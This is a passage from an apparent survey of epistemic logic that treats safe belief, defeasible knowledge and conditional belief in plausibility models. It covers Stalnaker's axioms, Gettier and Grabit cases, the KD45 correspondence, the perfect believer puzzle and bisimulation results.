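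- The axiom .2 is ◇□φ → □◇φ. It corresponds to the condition that for any two states at least as plausible as s, some state is at least as plausible as both.
- The axiom .3 is □(□φ → ψ) ∨ □(□ψ → φ). Given reflexivity and transitivity, it corresponds to the condition that any two states at least as plausible as s are comparable.

Adding .2 to S4 gives S4.2, and adding .3 gives the stronger logic S4.3. If two states are comparable, one of them is at least as plausible as both, so .3 implies .2. To show that .3 holds when states are comparable, suppose both of its disjuncts are false at s. Then there are states t and u, each at least as plausible as s, such that □φ is true and ψ false at t, while □ψ is true and φ false at u. If t ≤ u, then □ψ at u makes ψ true at t, and if u ≤ t, then □φ at t makes φ true at u, so both cases lead to a contradiction. Gougeon objects in *Basing Belief on Quasi-Factive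 Evidence* that the epistemic meaning of .3 is unclear and that it has no independent justification.

The complete logic of S5 knowledge and safe belief needs only a few axioms. Baltag and Smets use the S5 axioms for K and the S4 axioms for □, and add Kφ → □φ and

K(φ ∨ □ψ) ∧ K(ψ ∨ □φ) → Kφ ∨ Kψ,

which requires all states in a cell to be comparable. They prove that the system is complete for plausibility models and decidable, which solves a problem that Board had left open.

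Belief is definable from safe belief alone:

Bφ ↔ ◇□φ.

If the agent believes φ, let m be one of the most plausible states in the cell. The states at least as plausible as m are exactly the most plausible ones, and φ is true at all of them, so □φ is true at m. Since m is at least as plausible as the actual state, ◇□φ is true there. Conversely, if □φ is true at some state t in the cell, then φ is true at the most plausible states, because they are all at least as plausible as t. So an agent believes φ exactly when, for all it defeasibly knows, it defeasibly knows φ.

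Conditional belief is definable from □ and K together, but not from □ alone, since it depends on how the agent ranks states less plausible than the actual one. The agent believes ψ on learning φ if and only if either it knows that φ is false or its cell contains a φ-state at which □(φ → ψ) is true.

Stalnaker reached the definition of belief without an ordering. He began with S4 for knowledge, written □, and added five axioms relating it to belief.

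| Axiom | Formula |
|---|---|
| Beliefs are consistent | Bφ → ¬B¬φ |
| Knowledge implies belief | □φ → Bφ |
| The agent knows what it believes | Bφ → □Bφ |
| The agent knows what it does not believe | ¬Bφ → □¬Bφ |
| Belief implies believing that one knows | Bφ → B□φ |

Suppose Bφ. The last axiom gives B□φ, and consistency then gives ¬B¬□φ. Since knowledge implies belief, ¬□¬□φ follows, which is ◇□φ. Conversely, suppose ◇□φ. Since knowledge implies belief, ◇Bφ follows, and by the fourth axiom this implies Bφ. Replacing B with ◇□ turns the consistency of belief into the axiom .2, so Stalnaker's assumptions yield S4.2.

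Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, doubt that the second and fifth axioms can both hold of the same notion. If knowledge requires having the evidence, it surely implies belief, but a person can be certain of φ without being certain that she now has evidence that guarantees φ. If knowledge requires only that such evidence exist, then being certain of φ plausibly does involve being certain that the evidence exists, but evidence that nobody has found does not make anyone believe φ. They therefore separate knowing from being able to come to know, and give S5 to the first and S4 to the second. Safe belief differs from both. It depends on truths the agent may never learn, as the secret look showed, but it always implies belief because it is a condition on beliefs the agent already has.

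### Without positive introspection

Timothy Williamson rejects positive introspection for knowledge, arguing that it leads to paradox if knowledge requires a margin for error. In *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, Dominik Klein, Olivier Roy and Norbert Gratzl find that what happens to Stalnaker's notion of belief without positive introspection depends on which of his assumptions one keeps.

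If we keep the five axioms in the table, the logic of belief is still exactly KD45, and Bφ ↔ ◇□φ is still provable because the derivation above did not use positive introspection.

If one instead drops the five axioms and merely defines belief as ◇□, keeping the truth axiom and .2 for knowledge, an agent may believe φ and believe ψ without believing their conjunction. Their example has four states. From w₁ the agent can access w₁, w₂ and w₃, from w₂ it can access w₂ and w₄, from w₃ it can access w₃ and w₄, and from w₄ only w₄. Let φ be true at w₂ and w₄, and ψ at w₃ and w₄. The agent knows φ at w₂ and ψ at w₃, so at w₁ it believes each. But it knows "φ and ψ" only at w₄, which it cannot access from w₁. If accessibility were transitive, it could access w₄ from w₁ and would believe the conjunction there.

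Positive and negative introspection for belief fail too. The agent's beliefs still have a weaker kind of coherence, because it never believes a Moore sentence about itself, "φ is true and I do not believe it". If it did, at some accessible state it would know both φ and that it does not believe φ, but knowing φ at a state implies believing it there. Klein, Roy and Gratzl show that axiomatising the logic requires an infinite series of increasingly strong principles of this kind.

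Their hiring example shows how weak such belief is. A company with n qualified applicants decides to hire two, and an agent who does not know which two believes of every applicant that she will get a job. Any two of these beliefs can be true together, so they meet the consistency requirement. Yet however the agent distributes its confidence, some applicant has a probability of at most 2/n. With a hundred applicants, the agent believes of at least one that she will get a job, although the probability is at most 2 per cent, and does not believe that she will be rejected, although the probability of that is at least 98 per cent. It is hard to see why this should be called belief. So if one gives up positive introspection, the five axioms seem a better starting point than the definition.

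### Smith's conclusion as a model

Defeasible knowledge handles Gettier's case as its inventors intended. Let f be "Jones owns a Ford" and b be "Brown is in Barcelona", and write the four states as fb, f¬b, ¬fb and ¬f¬b. Smith finds the two f-states most plausible. He has no evidence about Brown, so we can suppose he considers fb and f¬b equally plausible, and likewise ¬fb and ¬f¬b. The actual state is ¬fb.

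Smith believes "f or b" because it is true at both f-states. It is also true at the actual state, ¬fb, so his belief is true. If he learns that Jones has no Ford, only ¬fb and ¬f¬b remain. Since "f or b" is false at ¬f¬b, he would give it up, so his true belief is not safe. He would also give it up if he considered it less plausible that Brown is in Barcelona than that he is somewhere else.

If Smith instead had a hunch that Brown was in Barcelona, and so ranked the states fb < f¬b < ¬fb < ¬f¬b, he would still believe his conclusion after learning that Jones has no Ford. The only state where the conclusion is false, ¬f¬b, would be less plausible than the actual one, so on Stalnaker's definition he would know that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In the formal version, then, a groundless ranking can turn a true belief into knowledge. Philosophers dispute whether the original theory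 has similar consequences. John Turri argues that it counts some standard Gettier cases as knowledge, and *Defeasibility and gettierization* defends the theory against him.

### Knowledge by luck

If the actual state is among the most plausible, then the states at least as plausible as it are exactly the most plausible ones. □φ is true there when φ is true at all the former, and Bφ when φ is true at all the latter, so □φ and Bφ have the same truth value at the actual state for every φ, and every belief the agent has is defeasible knowledge. This happens whenever the agent has no false beliefs, because an agent always believes that the actual state is among those it finds most plausible.

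Alice therefore "knows" that the covered coin shows heads before anyone has looked at it. She believes it only because the referee usually prefers heads, and if he had broken that habit, her belief would be false. A person who correctly believes that her lottery ticket will lose is in a similar position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* calls the view that knowledge is incompatible with luck the incompatibility thesis, and Alice's case is hard to reconcile with it.

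One defence is to read belief as Stalnaker does, as subjective certainty. Under his axiom Bφ → B□φ, whoever believes φ also believes that she knows φ. Bjorndahl and Özgün contrast this with a weaker use of the word. Someone who says "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure" is not expressing certainty, while someone who believes that nothing travels faster than light may well be. Alice expects heads but would hardly claim to know it, so if belief is certainty, she does not believe that the coin shows heads. The model should then make h and t equally plausible, which leaves no knowledge of heads to explain. But the ordering can then no longer represent ordinary expectations, which is what the covered-coin example used it for.

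The defence also needs a second step, because people can be certain for bad reasons. Suppose Alice is certain that the coin shows heads because of a hunch, and she is right by chance. A defender can reply that she must also falsely believe that her hunch is reliable, and add this belief to the model. In the most plausible state, the hunch is reliable and the coin shows heads. Two other states are less plausible than this one and as plausible as each other. The hunch is unreliable in both, and the coin shows heads in one and tails in the other. The actual state is the one with an unreliable hunch and heads. If Alice learns that the hunch is unreliable, she no longer believes that the coin shows heads, so her belief is not safe. On this view, the two-state model gave the wrong result because it left out whether the hunch is reliable.

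This reply is good, but it does not help with the original Alice, who is right about the referee's habits and makes no mistake about her evidence. For her, a defender must either insist that she does not believe heads or bring back the justification condition that Lehrer and Paxson included and the formal version omits. A plausibility ordering records how an agent ranks the states but not her reasons, so the justification would have to come from somewhere else. Baltag and Smets do not decide which notion is real knowledge. They reserve the word "knowledge" for K and call □ "safe belief", which seems wiser, since safety is a precise condition that a lucky belief can also satisfy.

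### Misleading truths

Cases of luck suggest that safety is not sufficient for knowledge, and other cases suggest that it is not necessary. In an example of Lehrer and Paxson's, a man sees Tom Grabit, whom he knows well, steal a book from the library. Unknown to him, Tom's mother has said that Tom was thousands of miles away that day and that his identical twin John was in the library. But she is a pathological liar, and John does not exist. If the witness learned what she had said but not that it was false, he would have to doubt what he saw. Yet most people think that he knows Tom stole the book, and that her lies make no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists misleading evidence that one does not possess among the controversial cases for theories of knowledge.

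On Stalnaker's definition, the witness does not know that Tom stole the book. Suppose there are three possible states. At a, Tom stole it and his mother has said nothing. At b, his twin stole it and she has truthfully said so. At c, the actual state, Tom stole it and she has lied that his twin did. The witness ranks them a < b < c, from most to least plausible. If he learned what she had said, he would believe that the twin did it, so his belief about Tom is not safe. If he also learned that she had lied, he would again believe that Tom did it. But the definition requires a belief to survive learning any truth, including one that misleads when taken alone.

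Lehrer and Paxson answered by narrowing the notion of a defeater. On their account, a truth defeats someone's justification only if the person is justified in believing it to be false. The witness had no reason to believe anything about Mrs Grabit, so her story is not a defeater. This repair is not available in a plausibility model, where any truth that would overturn a belief is one the agent already believes to be false. If the witness had no opinion about whether Mrs Grabit had told her story, she would have told it in some of the most plausible states, and Tom would be the thief in those states, as he is in all the most plausible ones. By the AGM postulate of Vacuity, the witness would then still believe in Tom's guilt on hearing the story. To exclude the story as a defeater, we would need to ask whether the witness's disbelief in it is justified, which the ordering does not represent.

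One can also hold that the witness knows until he hears the story and then stops knowing. This is the usual meaning of "defeasible" in discussions such as Moeller's *Defeasible Knowledge* (2014), where a person can lose knowledge on receiving counterevidence. Safe belief is defeasible in a different sense. False information can overturn it, but learning a truth about plain facts cannot, so if the story would shake the witness's belief, he did not have defeasible knowledge in the first place.

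A mistaken belief about something else can defeat knowledge, just as a misleading truth can. In the earlier example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith will vote for it (q), and his ordering ranks p¬q and ¬pq as equally plausible. Suppose he is right about p but wrong about q. If he learned that p and q are not both true, he would stop believing p. His mistake about Ms Smith's vote therefore prevents him from knowing p, however good his evidence for it.

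A partial ordering avoids this. Suppose one state is at least as plausible as another exactly when every basic belief of Abe's that fails at the first also fails at the second. Then p¬q and ¬pq are incomparable, the only states at least as plausible as p¬q are pq and p¬q itself, and □p is true at p¬q. This ordering satisfies .2, because pq is at least as plausible as every other state, but it violates .3. However, □p no longer guarantees that Abe's belief in p would survive learning any truth. Once he learns that p and q are not both true, p¬q and ¬pq are both most plausible, and on the usual rule he gives up p even though □p was true.

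According to Baltag and colleagues, Stalnaker thinks S4.2 is the true logic of knowledge and argues against the defeasibility theory because it supports S4.3. They try to reconcile the theory with S4.2 by defining belief as ◇□ at the actual state, even after the news has removed some states. Under this definition, knowledge in S4.2 again coincides with true belief that no truth would defeat. In our example, Abe keeps his belief in p after the news, because p¬q is then the only state at least as plausible as itself.

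But the rule achieves this by making Abe's beliefs depend on which state is actual, even when his information is the same. If ¬pq had been actual, he would have kept q instead. If ¬p¬q had been actual, he would have come to believe both p and ¬p, because p¬q and ¬pq are each more plausible than that state. This is the difficulty Gougeon describes, that deleting states can take a model outside the class in which ◇□ behaves like belief. Under the usual rule, Abe's beliefs at least depend on what he has learned.

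### Weakly safe belief and strong belief

Baltag and Smets define two other notions that are easy to confuse with safe belief. A proposition is weakly safe if it is true at the actual state and at every strictly more plausible state. They show that a proposition is weakly safe exactly when learning a truth would never lead the agent to believe its negation, though the agent might lose its opinion. Suppose φ is weakly safe at s and P is any truth. If s is among the most plausible P-states, φ is true at one of them. Otherwise, all the most plausible P-states are strictly more plausible than s, so φ is true at all of them. In both cases, the agent does not believe that φ is false after learning P.

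Smith's conclusion is weakly safe on the first ordering, where he had no opinion about Brown. If he learned that Jones has no Ford, he would become undecided about "f or b", but no truth would make him reject it. Alice's belief in heads after Bob's secret look is not even weakly safe, since one truth would make her believe in tails. Weak safety does not imply belief. If Ann finds heads and tails equally plausible and the coin lies heads up, heads is weakly safe for her even though she has no opinion about it.

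An agent strongly believes φ when its cell contains φ-states and all of them are more plausible than every state where φ is false. Baltag and Smets give an equivalent condition: the agent believes φ and would still believe it after any news, true or false, except news that it knows to be incompatible with φ. Their example is the presumption of innocence, which asks jurors to regard the accused as innocent until the evidence rules this out. The term "strong belief" comes from game theory. Stalnaker used it for subjective certainty, which Baltag and colleagues call full belief.

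Unlike a safe belief, a strong belief can be false. After the secret look, Alice strongly believes that Bob has not looked, because h₀ and t₀ are both more plausible than h₁ and t₁, and she is wrong. A true strong belief is always safe, since every state where it is false is less plausible than the actual state. But a safe belief need not be strong. If Bob had not looked and h₀ were the actual state, Alice's belief in heads would be safe but not strong, because t₀ is more plausible than h₁.

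Strong belief is also unusual in that an agent may strongly believe something without strongly believing its consequences. Alice strongly believes that the coin lies heads up and that Bob has not looked, since this is true only at h₀, her most plausible state, but she does not strongly believe that the coin lies heads up. When she learns that if the coin lies heads up, Bob knows it, she has to give up either her belief that it lies heads up or her belief that Bob has not looked. Only the second is a strong belief, so she keeps it and wrongly concludes that the coin lies tails up.

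## Comparison with KD45 belief and S5 knowledge

The logic of plain belief in plausibility models is exactly KD45, so the ordering does not change it. The ordering matters more for knowledge, because we can define S5 knowledge from conditional belief but not from plain belief.

### From an ordering to KD45

Let sRt mean that t is one of the most plausible states in the agent's information cell at s. The agent believes φ at s if φ is true at every t with sRt, so the distribution law holds for any plausibility ordering. The other axioms of KD45 require R to be serial, transitive and Euclidean.

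The cell at s contains s, so it is not empty. Because the ordering is well-founded, the cell has a most plausible member, which is accessible from s. R is therefore serial.

Suppose t is accessible from s. Then t belongs to the cell of s, so the agent has the same cell, ordering, and most plausible states at both. The same states are therefore accessible from t as from s. If u is accessible from t, it is accessible from s, so R is transitive. If u is accessible from s, it is accessible from t, so R is Euclidean. The truth axiom fails whenever the actual state is not among the most plausible.

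These arguments use less than the full strength of Board's conditions.

| Law of belief | What the ordering must satisfy | Board's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | nothing | none |
| Consistency | The cell has a most plausible member | R2 (well-foundedness) and R4 (the actual state is conceivable) |
| Positive introspection | At each of the most plausible states, the agent counts no further states as most plausible | R3 (the same ordering throughout the cell) |
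| Negative introspection | At each of the most plausible states, the agent still counts all of them as most plausible | R3 |

R1, which makes the ordering connected and transitive, does not appear in the table. When Ann could not compare a forgetful friend with either train, her beliefs before any news still obeyed KD45. She violated Vacuity, but that law concerns conditional belief. The plausibility of KD45 therefore does not support requiring orderings to be connected or transitive.

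The proof also works for beliefs conditional on any fixed φ, if we replace the most plausible states with the most plausible φ-states. Only seriality can fail, because a cell may contain no φ-states. So wherever the agent considers φ possible, its beliefs conditional on φ obey KD45, and a single ordering determines a separate KD45 relation for each such φ.

### From KD45 back to an ordering

Conversely, every KD45 model comes from some ordering. Let R be a serial, transitive and Euclidean relation, and let R(s) be the set of states accessible from s. Because R is transitive and Euclidean, R(t) = R(s) whenever t is in R(s), so the agent has the same beliefs at t as at s. We can build the ordering in two steps.

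1. Put s and t in the same information cell when R(s) = R(t). This is sameness in one respect, so it is an equivalence relation. R(s) lies inside the cell of s, because every t in R(s) has R(t) = R(s).
2. Within each cell, make the accessible states equally plausible, make all the other states equally plausible too, and rank the accessible states above the others. Leave states in different cells incomparable.

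The resulting relation is reflexive and transitive, and it is connected within each cell. Each cell has at most two levels, so every non-empty set of states in it has a most plausible member. The most plausible states in the cell of s are exactly those in R(s), which is not empty because R is serial. The agent therefore believes the same things in the new model as in the old one. With several agents, we repeat the construction for each.

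The two proofs and the completeness theorem for KD45 together imply that a formula about plain belief is true at every state of every plausibility model if and only if the KD45 axioms prove it.

When Ann believed her brother's false claim that the coin lay tails up, her belief relation R had one arrow from s to t and one from t to itself. Since R(s) = R(t) = {t}, the construction puts s and t in a single cell, with t more plausible than s.

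Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009) prove in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief* that every KD45 relation has exactly one partition satisfying both Kφ → Bφ (the agent believes what it knows) and Bφ → KBφ (the agent knows its own beliefs), so the cells in step 1 are the only possible choice. By Bφ → KBφ, the agent has the same accessible states throughout a cell, so states with different accessible sets belong to different cells. By Kφ → Bφ, R(s) lies inside the cell of s. If R(s) = R(t), the cells of s and t therefore overlap, and overlapping cells of a partition are identical.

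A KD45 model determines the agent's information cells, but the converse fails because any non-empty subset of a cell could be its set of most plausible states.

### What KD45 leaves out

Step 2 put all the remaining states on one level, but R did not require this. If a cell contains three states, x, y and z, and x is the most plausible, then y and z can be ranked in three ways.

| Ranking | Belief now | On learning "not x" | On learning "not y" | On learning "not z" |
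|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < y < z | x | y | x | x |
| x < z < y | x | z | x | x |
| x first, y and z tied | x | y or z, with no view as to which | x | x |

In KD45, all three are the same model, with an arrow from every state to x. Their differences show up only when the agent learns that x is not actual.

Keeping only the set of most plausible states loses more information about the ranking as the number of states grows. Three states allow thirteen rankings, including those with ties, but only seven non-empty sets of most plausible states. Ten states allow more than a hundred million rankings but only 1,023 such sets.

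The tied ranking describes an agent that falls back on its knowledge when its beliefs turn out to be false. Aucher proposes a principle that amounts to requiring such rankings:

B¬ψ → (B^ψ φ → K(ψ → φ)).

According to this principle, an agent that disbelieves ψ would believe, on learning ψ, only what it already knows to follow from ψ. The ranking x < y < z violates it. Let ψ be "not x" and φ be "y". The agent disbelieves ψ and would believe φ on learning ψ, but it does not know that φ follows from ψ, because z is also possible. The principle holds for all propositions only when no cell has more than two levels. If an agent obeys the principle, we can work out all its conditional beliefs from its KD45 relation. But the principle also forbids the ordinary reaction of someone who learns that the coin does not lie tails up and concludes that it lies heads up.

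### Beliefs that survive any news

Conditional beliefs also determine what the agent knows. For any proposition P, the following are equivalent:

1. The agent knows P.
2. The agent would believe P on learning any proposition at all, true or false.
3. The agent would believe P on learning not-P.

If the agent knows P, then P is true throughout its cell, including at the most plausible Q-states for any Q, so 1 implies 2. Since 2 covers the case where Q is not-P, 2 implies 3. If the agent does not know P, its cell contains a state where P is false, and so a most plausible such state. The agent would therefore not believe P on learning not-P, and 3 fails.

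Condition 3 may look absurd, since by the Success postulate the agent would also believe not-P. Its beliefs would then be contradictory, which happens only when it knows that the news is false. Baltag and Smets read the condition as expressing that the agent cannot accept the negation of P as evidence. In a language with conditional belief, we can therefore treat Kφ as an abbreviation of B^¬φ φ, or equivalently of B^¬φ ⊥. (Aucher calls the latter "safe belief", but it is S5 knowledge and not the weaker notion □.)

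In the drawer example, Ann believes that the coin lies tails up but would give up this belief if she learned it was false, so she does not know it. She does know that the coin is not both heads up and tails up, because there is no state in her cell where it is both.

By the equivalence, a dogmatist who would hold on to P whatever he learned satisfies condition 2 and so knows P. But P must then be true, because the actual state always belongs to the cell. So no plausibility model contains a dogmatist with a false belief, as Baltag and Smets acknowledge. The equivalence therefore holds only for agents who never treat a falsehood as settled.

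### Why plain belief cannot define S5 knowledge

Plain belief is not enough for such a definition. Halpern and colleagues prove that no formula built from basic facts and plain belief is equivalent to Kp, even if we assume all the axioms of KD45 and S5 together with Kφ → Bφ and Bφ → KBφ. Their proof uses a model with three states. We can interpret p, the only basic fact, as "the coin lies heads up", and the states as follows:

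- At a, Ann has looked and seen heads.
- At b, she has not looked, but her brother has told her that the coin lies heads up, and he is right.
- At c, she has not looked, and her brother has told her the same thing, but the coin lies tails up.

An agent's cells are {a} and {b, c}, with b more plausible than c. She believes p at all three states but knows it only at a.

Any formula built from p using "not", "and" and Ann's plain beliefs has the same truth value at a and b. This holds for p, which is true at both states, and "not" and "and" preserve the agreement. Belief also preserves it, because Ann believes φ at all three states if φ is true at both a and b, and at none of them if φ is false at both. Since Kp is true at a and false at b, no such formula is equivalent to Kp. Conditional belief does distinguish the two states, because B^¬p p is true at a and false at b.

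This result is consistent with the uniqueness of the partition. Someone who can inspect the whole belief relation can work out the cells, since the arrow from a leads to a and the arrow from b leads to b. But a formula about belief describes only what is true at the states the arrows lead to, and no such formula can distinguish a from b. Halpern and colleagues say that belief defines S5 knowledge implicitly but not explicitly. The two kinds of definability coincide in first-order logic, by Beth's theorem, but not in modal logic.

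Halpern and colleagues find the opposite pattern for weaker notions of knowledge. The logic S4.4 keeps negative introspection only for truths, in the form φ → (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ). All its theorems follow from KD45 if we define knowledge as true belief, Kφ ↔ φ ∧ Bφ. They conclude that neither S4.4 nor any weaker logic captures the difference between knowledge and true belief.

Since S4.3, the logic of safe belief, is weaker than S4.4, their conclusion covers safe belief too. In a cell of two states, such as Alice's for the covered coin, safe belief and true belief coincide. With more states they can differ, as they did after Bob's secret look, when Alice's belief in heads was true but not safe. So the laws of □ allow but do not require us to read it as true belief, and once the language includes conditional belief, we can describe the truth that would overturn Alice's belief. The criticism is therefore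 fair if we consider S4.3 alone, but it does not show that safe belief is only true belief.

### The puzzle of the perfect believer

Several principles about knowledge and belief each seem reasonable on their own. The table shows which of them hold in plausibility models when we read "knows" as K, and which hold when we read it as □.

| Principle | Formula | Holds for K | Holds for □ |
|---|---|---|---|
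| The agent believes what it knows | Kφ → Bφ | yes | yes |
| It knows what it believes | Bφ → KBφ | yes | yes |
| It knows what it does not believe | ¬Bφ → K¬Bφ | yes | yes |
| It knows what it does not know | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | yes | no |
| If it believes something, it believes that it knows it | Bφ → BKφ | no | yes |
| If it believes that it knows something, it does know it | BKφ → Kφ | yes | no |

The last two formulas together imply Bφ → Kφ, so every belief is knowledge and therefore true. An agent like this is a perfect believer. This result is puzzling because there are reasons to accept both formulas.

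The case for Bφ → BKφ depends on reading belief as certainty, as Stalnaker does, because a person who is certain of something takes herself to know it.

BKφ → Kφ looks less natural, since people often think they know things that they do not. But it follows from three familiar principles:

1. Suppose the agent does not know φ. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ.
2. Since it believes what it knows, it believes that it does not know φ.
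3. Since its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe that it knows φ.

So if the agent does believe that it knows φ, it knows φ.

In the covered coin example, the argument implies that Alice knows the coin lies heads up as soon as she is convinced of it, although she has not looked. Aucher reports Wiebe van der Hoek's result that four principles together make belief and knowledge the same: the consistency of belief, negative introspection, Kφ → Bφ and Bφ → BKφ. If we drop any one of them, there are models in which belief and knowledge differ.

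Logicians have proposed different solutions. Frans Voorbraak gives up Kφ → Bφ. What he calls objective knowledge is available to any device that processes information, even a thermostat, which need not have beliefs. This notion is coherent but does not help with Alice, who surely believes what she knows. Joseph Halpern keeps Kφ → Bφ only for plain facts. This blocks step 2 of the derivation, where the agent knows a fact about its own knowledge. Aucher finds the restriction somewhat ad hoc and thinks it most reasonable to give up negative introspection. Others reject Bφ → BKφ, denying that being convinced of something involves believing that one knows it.

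According to Baltag and Smets, the puzzle arises because people confuse two notions of knowledge. If knowledge is K, negative introspection holds but Bφ → BKφ fails. Alice believes that the coin lies heads up, but she knows that she would change her mind if she learned otherwise, so she knows that she does not know it in this sense. If knowledge is □, Bφ → BKφ holds because every belief is safe at the most plausible states, but negative introspection fails, as it did for Alice after Bob's secret look.

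Baltag and Smets also show that K□φ is equivalent to Kφ, because □φ is true throughout a cell exactly when φ is. An agent can therefore be sure that a belief is safe only when it already knows the belief in the stronger sense of K, although all its beliefs look equally safe to it.

On this diagnosis, those who give up negative introspection are right about □, and those who reject Bφ → BKφ are right about K. I find this a convincing explanation of why all the principles seem attractive, because no single notion in the model satisfies them all. It does not settle which notion the ordinary word "know" expresses, if it expresses only one.

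### False beliefs and negative introspection

Aucher argues against negative introspection using the example of a university professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. She does not know that it is on Thursday, because it isn't. By negative introspection she knows that she does not know this, and so she believes that she does not know it. She is then certain that the seminar is on Thursday while believing that she does not know that it is. The same argument applies to every false belief.

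Whether this is a problem depends on the notion of knowledge. If knowledge is K, the professor only has to believe that some news, true or false, would change her mind. She may well admit that she would give up her belief if her colleague told her that the seminar was on Tuesday, and most sensible people hold most of their beliefs this way. If knowledge is □, she would have to believe that some truth could change her mind. But she thinks her belief is true, so she believes that it is safe. The example therefore refutes negative introspection for □, and probably for knowledge in the everyday sense, but not for K.

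Defending K in this way makes it very demanding. Even if the seminar is on Thursday and the professor has read this in the timetable, she does not know it in the sense of K if a false but convincing message could persuade her otherwise. An agent also cannot mistakenly believe that it knows something in this sense, since BKφ → Kφ holds. If the professor had read a forged timetable and treated it as beyond question, no plausibility model could describe her, for the same reason that none can describe the dogmatist. The modeller would have to insist that she could in principle be persuaded. Aucher mentions misperception, lies and deception as sources of the mistaken beliefs that cause trouble for negative introspection, and in each case people may mistake bad information for good. S5 knowledge is better suited to a processor that reads its own local variables, or to a card player looking at her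 own hand.

Negative introspection for safe belief fails at a state exactly when □φ and □¬□φ are both false there. If □¬□φ is false, then ◇□φ is true, and ◇□φ is equivalent to Bφ. So the agent fails to know that it lacks safe belief in φ exactly when it believes φ unsafely. Unsafe beliefs include false beliefs, like the professor's, and true beliefs that some truth would overturn, like Alice's after the secret look.

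Halpern and colleagues consider a similar explanation for knowledge defined as true belief, where negative introspection also fails exactly when the agent does not know φ but believes that it does. They regard this explanation as hollow, because under that definition this happens only when the agent believes φ and φ is false. The objection does not apply to safe belief, since Alice is right about the coin and wrong only about whether her belief is safe.

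Negative introspection for safe belief (□) holds at every state of a cell only when all the states in the cell are equally plausible. Otherwise, some state s is less plausible than another, and if s is actual, the agent falsely believes that it is not. When all the states are equally plausible, K, □ and B coincide. Requiring negative introspection for safe belief would therefore bring back the perfect believer, whose beliefs all amount to knowledge.

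### How much of an ordering a language can express

Two models are equivalent for a language if no formula distinguishes them. Since there are infinitely many formulas, logicians look for a bisimulation, a way of matching states that guarantees agreement on all of them. For a language with one accessibility relation, matched states must agree on the basic facts, and if one has an arrow to some state, the other must have an arrow to a matching state. This definition works for KD45 belief and for S5 knowledge.

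The obvious definition of bisimulation for conditional belief, which uses the plausibility ordering as the relation, is too strict. Suppose the only basic fact is whether the coin lies heads or tails up, Ann is the only agent, and her cell contains three states, t₁ < h < t₂, with tails at t₁ and t₂ and heads at h. Ann has the same conditional beliefs throughout her cell, so no formula about them distinguishes t₁ from t₂. But h is more plausible than t₂, and no heads-state is more plausible than t₁, so t₁ and t₂ do not match on this definition.

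The mismatch arises because the language of conditional belief has no operator for the ordering itself. Instead, each condition φ has its own accessibility relation, which leads to the most plausible φ-states. Demey therefore defines a bisimulation with one requirement for every formula φ. If t is among the most plausible φ-states in the cell of one matched state, some state matching t must be among the most plausible φ-states in the cell of the other. He proves that matched states agree on every formula about knowledge and conditional belief, and that the converse holds when all cells are finite.

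Demey still considers this definition unsatisfactory. It refers to the truth of formulas as well as to the structure of the model, and it is hard to use. Proving that two models match requires showing that the same formulas are true in them, which is what the bisimulation was meant to establish.

One of his remedies is to add an operator [>], where [>]φ means that φ is true at every strictly more plausible state in the cell. A state is a most plausible φ-state when φ is true there and false at every strictly more plausible state, so conditional belief becomes definable:

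B^φ ψ ↔ K((φ ∧ [>]¬φ) → ψ).

Ordinary bisimulations for K and [>] then suffice, but the language is richer, since Demey proves that we cannot define [>] from knowledge, conditional belief and safe belief. In his example, two states agree on all the basic facts. The same formulas of the language without [>] are true whether the agent ranks one state above the other or treats them as tied.

Safe belief cannot be defined in terms of conditional belief. In the coin example, □"tails" is true at t₁ and false at t₂, but every formula in the language of conditional belief has the same truth value at both. The next table compares the languages on three pairs of one-agent models.

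| Language | x < y < z or x < z < y, with different facts at each state | t₁ < h < t₂ or just t₁ < h | Two states with the same facts, ranked or tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and plain belief | same formulas | same formulas | same formulas |
| Conditional belief | different | same formulas | same formulas |
| K and □ | different | different | same formulas |
| K and [>] | different | different | different |

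Andersen, Bolander and colleagues (2016), in *Bisimulation and expressivity for conditional belief, degrees of belief, and safe belief*, keep the language of conditional belief and loosen the bisimulation instead. They group the matching states in each cell and rank each group by its most plausible member. In the coin model, t₁ and t₂ form a group, so t₂ moves up to tie with t₁. The bisimulation then compares states by this adjusted ordering, checking both more and less plausible states. The definition looks circular because the matching determines the adjusted ordering and the ordering constrains the matching, but one can check whether any proposed matching satisfies it. They prove that, when all cells are finite, two states match in this sense if and only if they agree on every formula about knowledge and conditional belief.

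They prove the same theorem for a language with safe belief and for one with degrees of belief, in which an agent believes φ to degree n if φ is true throughout the n + 1 most plausible levels of its cell. All three languages include K, and both safe belief and degrees of belief are defined here on the adjusted ordering. So if a formula in one of these languages distinguishes two states, some formula in each of the others does too.

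The languages are not equally expressive, although Andersen and colleagues predicted in 2013 that they would be. They now report that they have disproved this prediction. By the definition given earlier, any formula about conditional belief has an equivalent in terms of K and □, but some formulas in K and □ have no equivalent in terms of conditional belief. The language of degrees of belief is incomparable with each of these two, meaning that in either pairing, each language contains formulas that have no equivalent in the other.

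The two sets of results are compatible. We can choose a different formula for each pair of states we want to separate, but for two formulas to be equivalent, they must have the same truth value in every model.

For example, a formula about degrees of belief mentions only finitely many degrees. Let k be the largest. Take two models with the same k + 1 most plausible levels, and below these add two states at which q is true, with r true at only one of them. If the models rank these two states in opposite orders, the agent would believe r on learning q in one model but not in the other. Yet the formula has the same truth value in both, because it depends only on the first k + 1 levels and on what is true somewhere in the cell. Conditional belief can depend on how states are ranked at any level.

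In the other direction, we can insert an extra level that differs from its neighbour only in a basic fact that a formula does not mention. If p is true at the two most plausible levels but false below them, the agent believes p to degree 1. If we remove one of the two levels, the agent no longer believes p to degree 1. Formulas about safe belief that do not mention the distinguishing fact have the same truth value in both models.

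A similar choice of facts separates safe belief from conditional belief. Let w₁ < w₂ < w₃, with p true only at w₂. If some fact q distinguishes w₁ from w₃, the adjustment leaves w₃ least plausible, and ◇p is true there because w₂ is more plausible. If w₁ and w₃ agree on every fact, w₃ moves up to join w₁, and ◇p becomes false at w₃. So under the adjusted definition, whether an agent safely believes not-p can depend on a fact unrelated to p. Baltag and Smets's original definition avoids this because it refers only to the states' plausibility.

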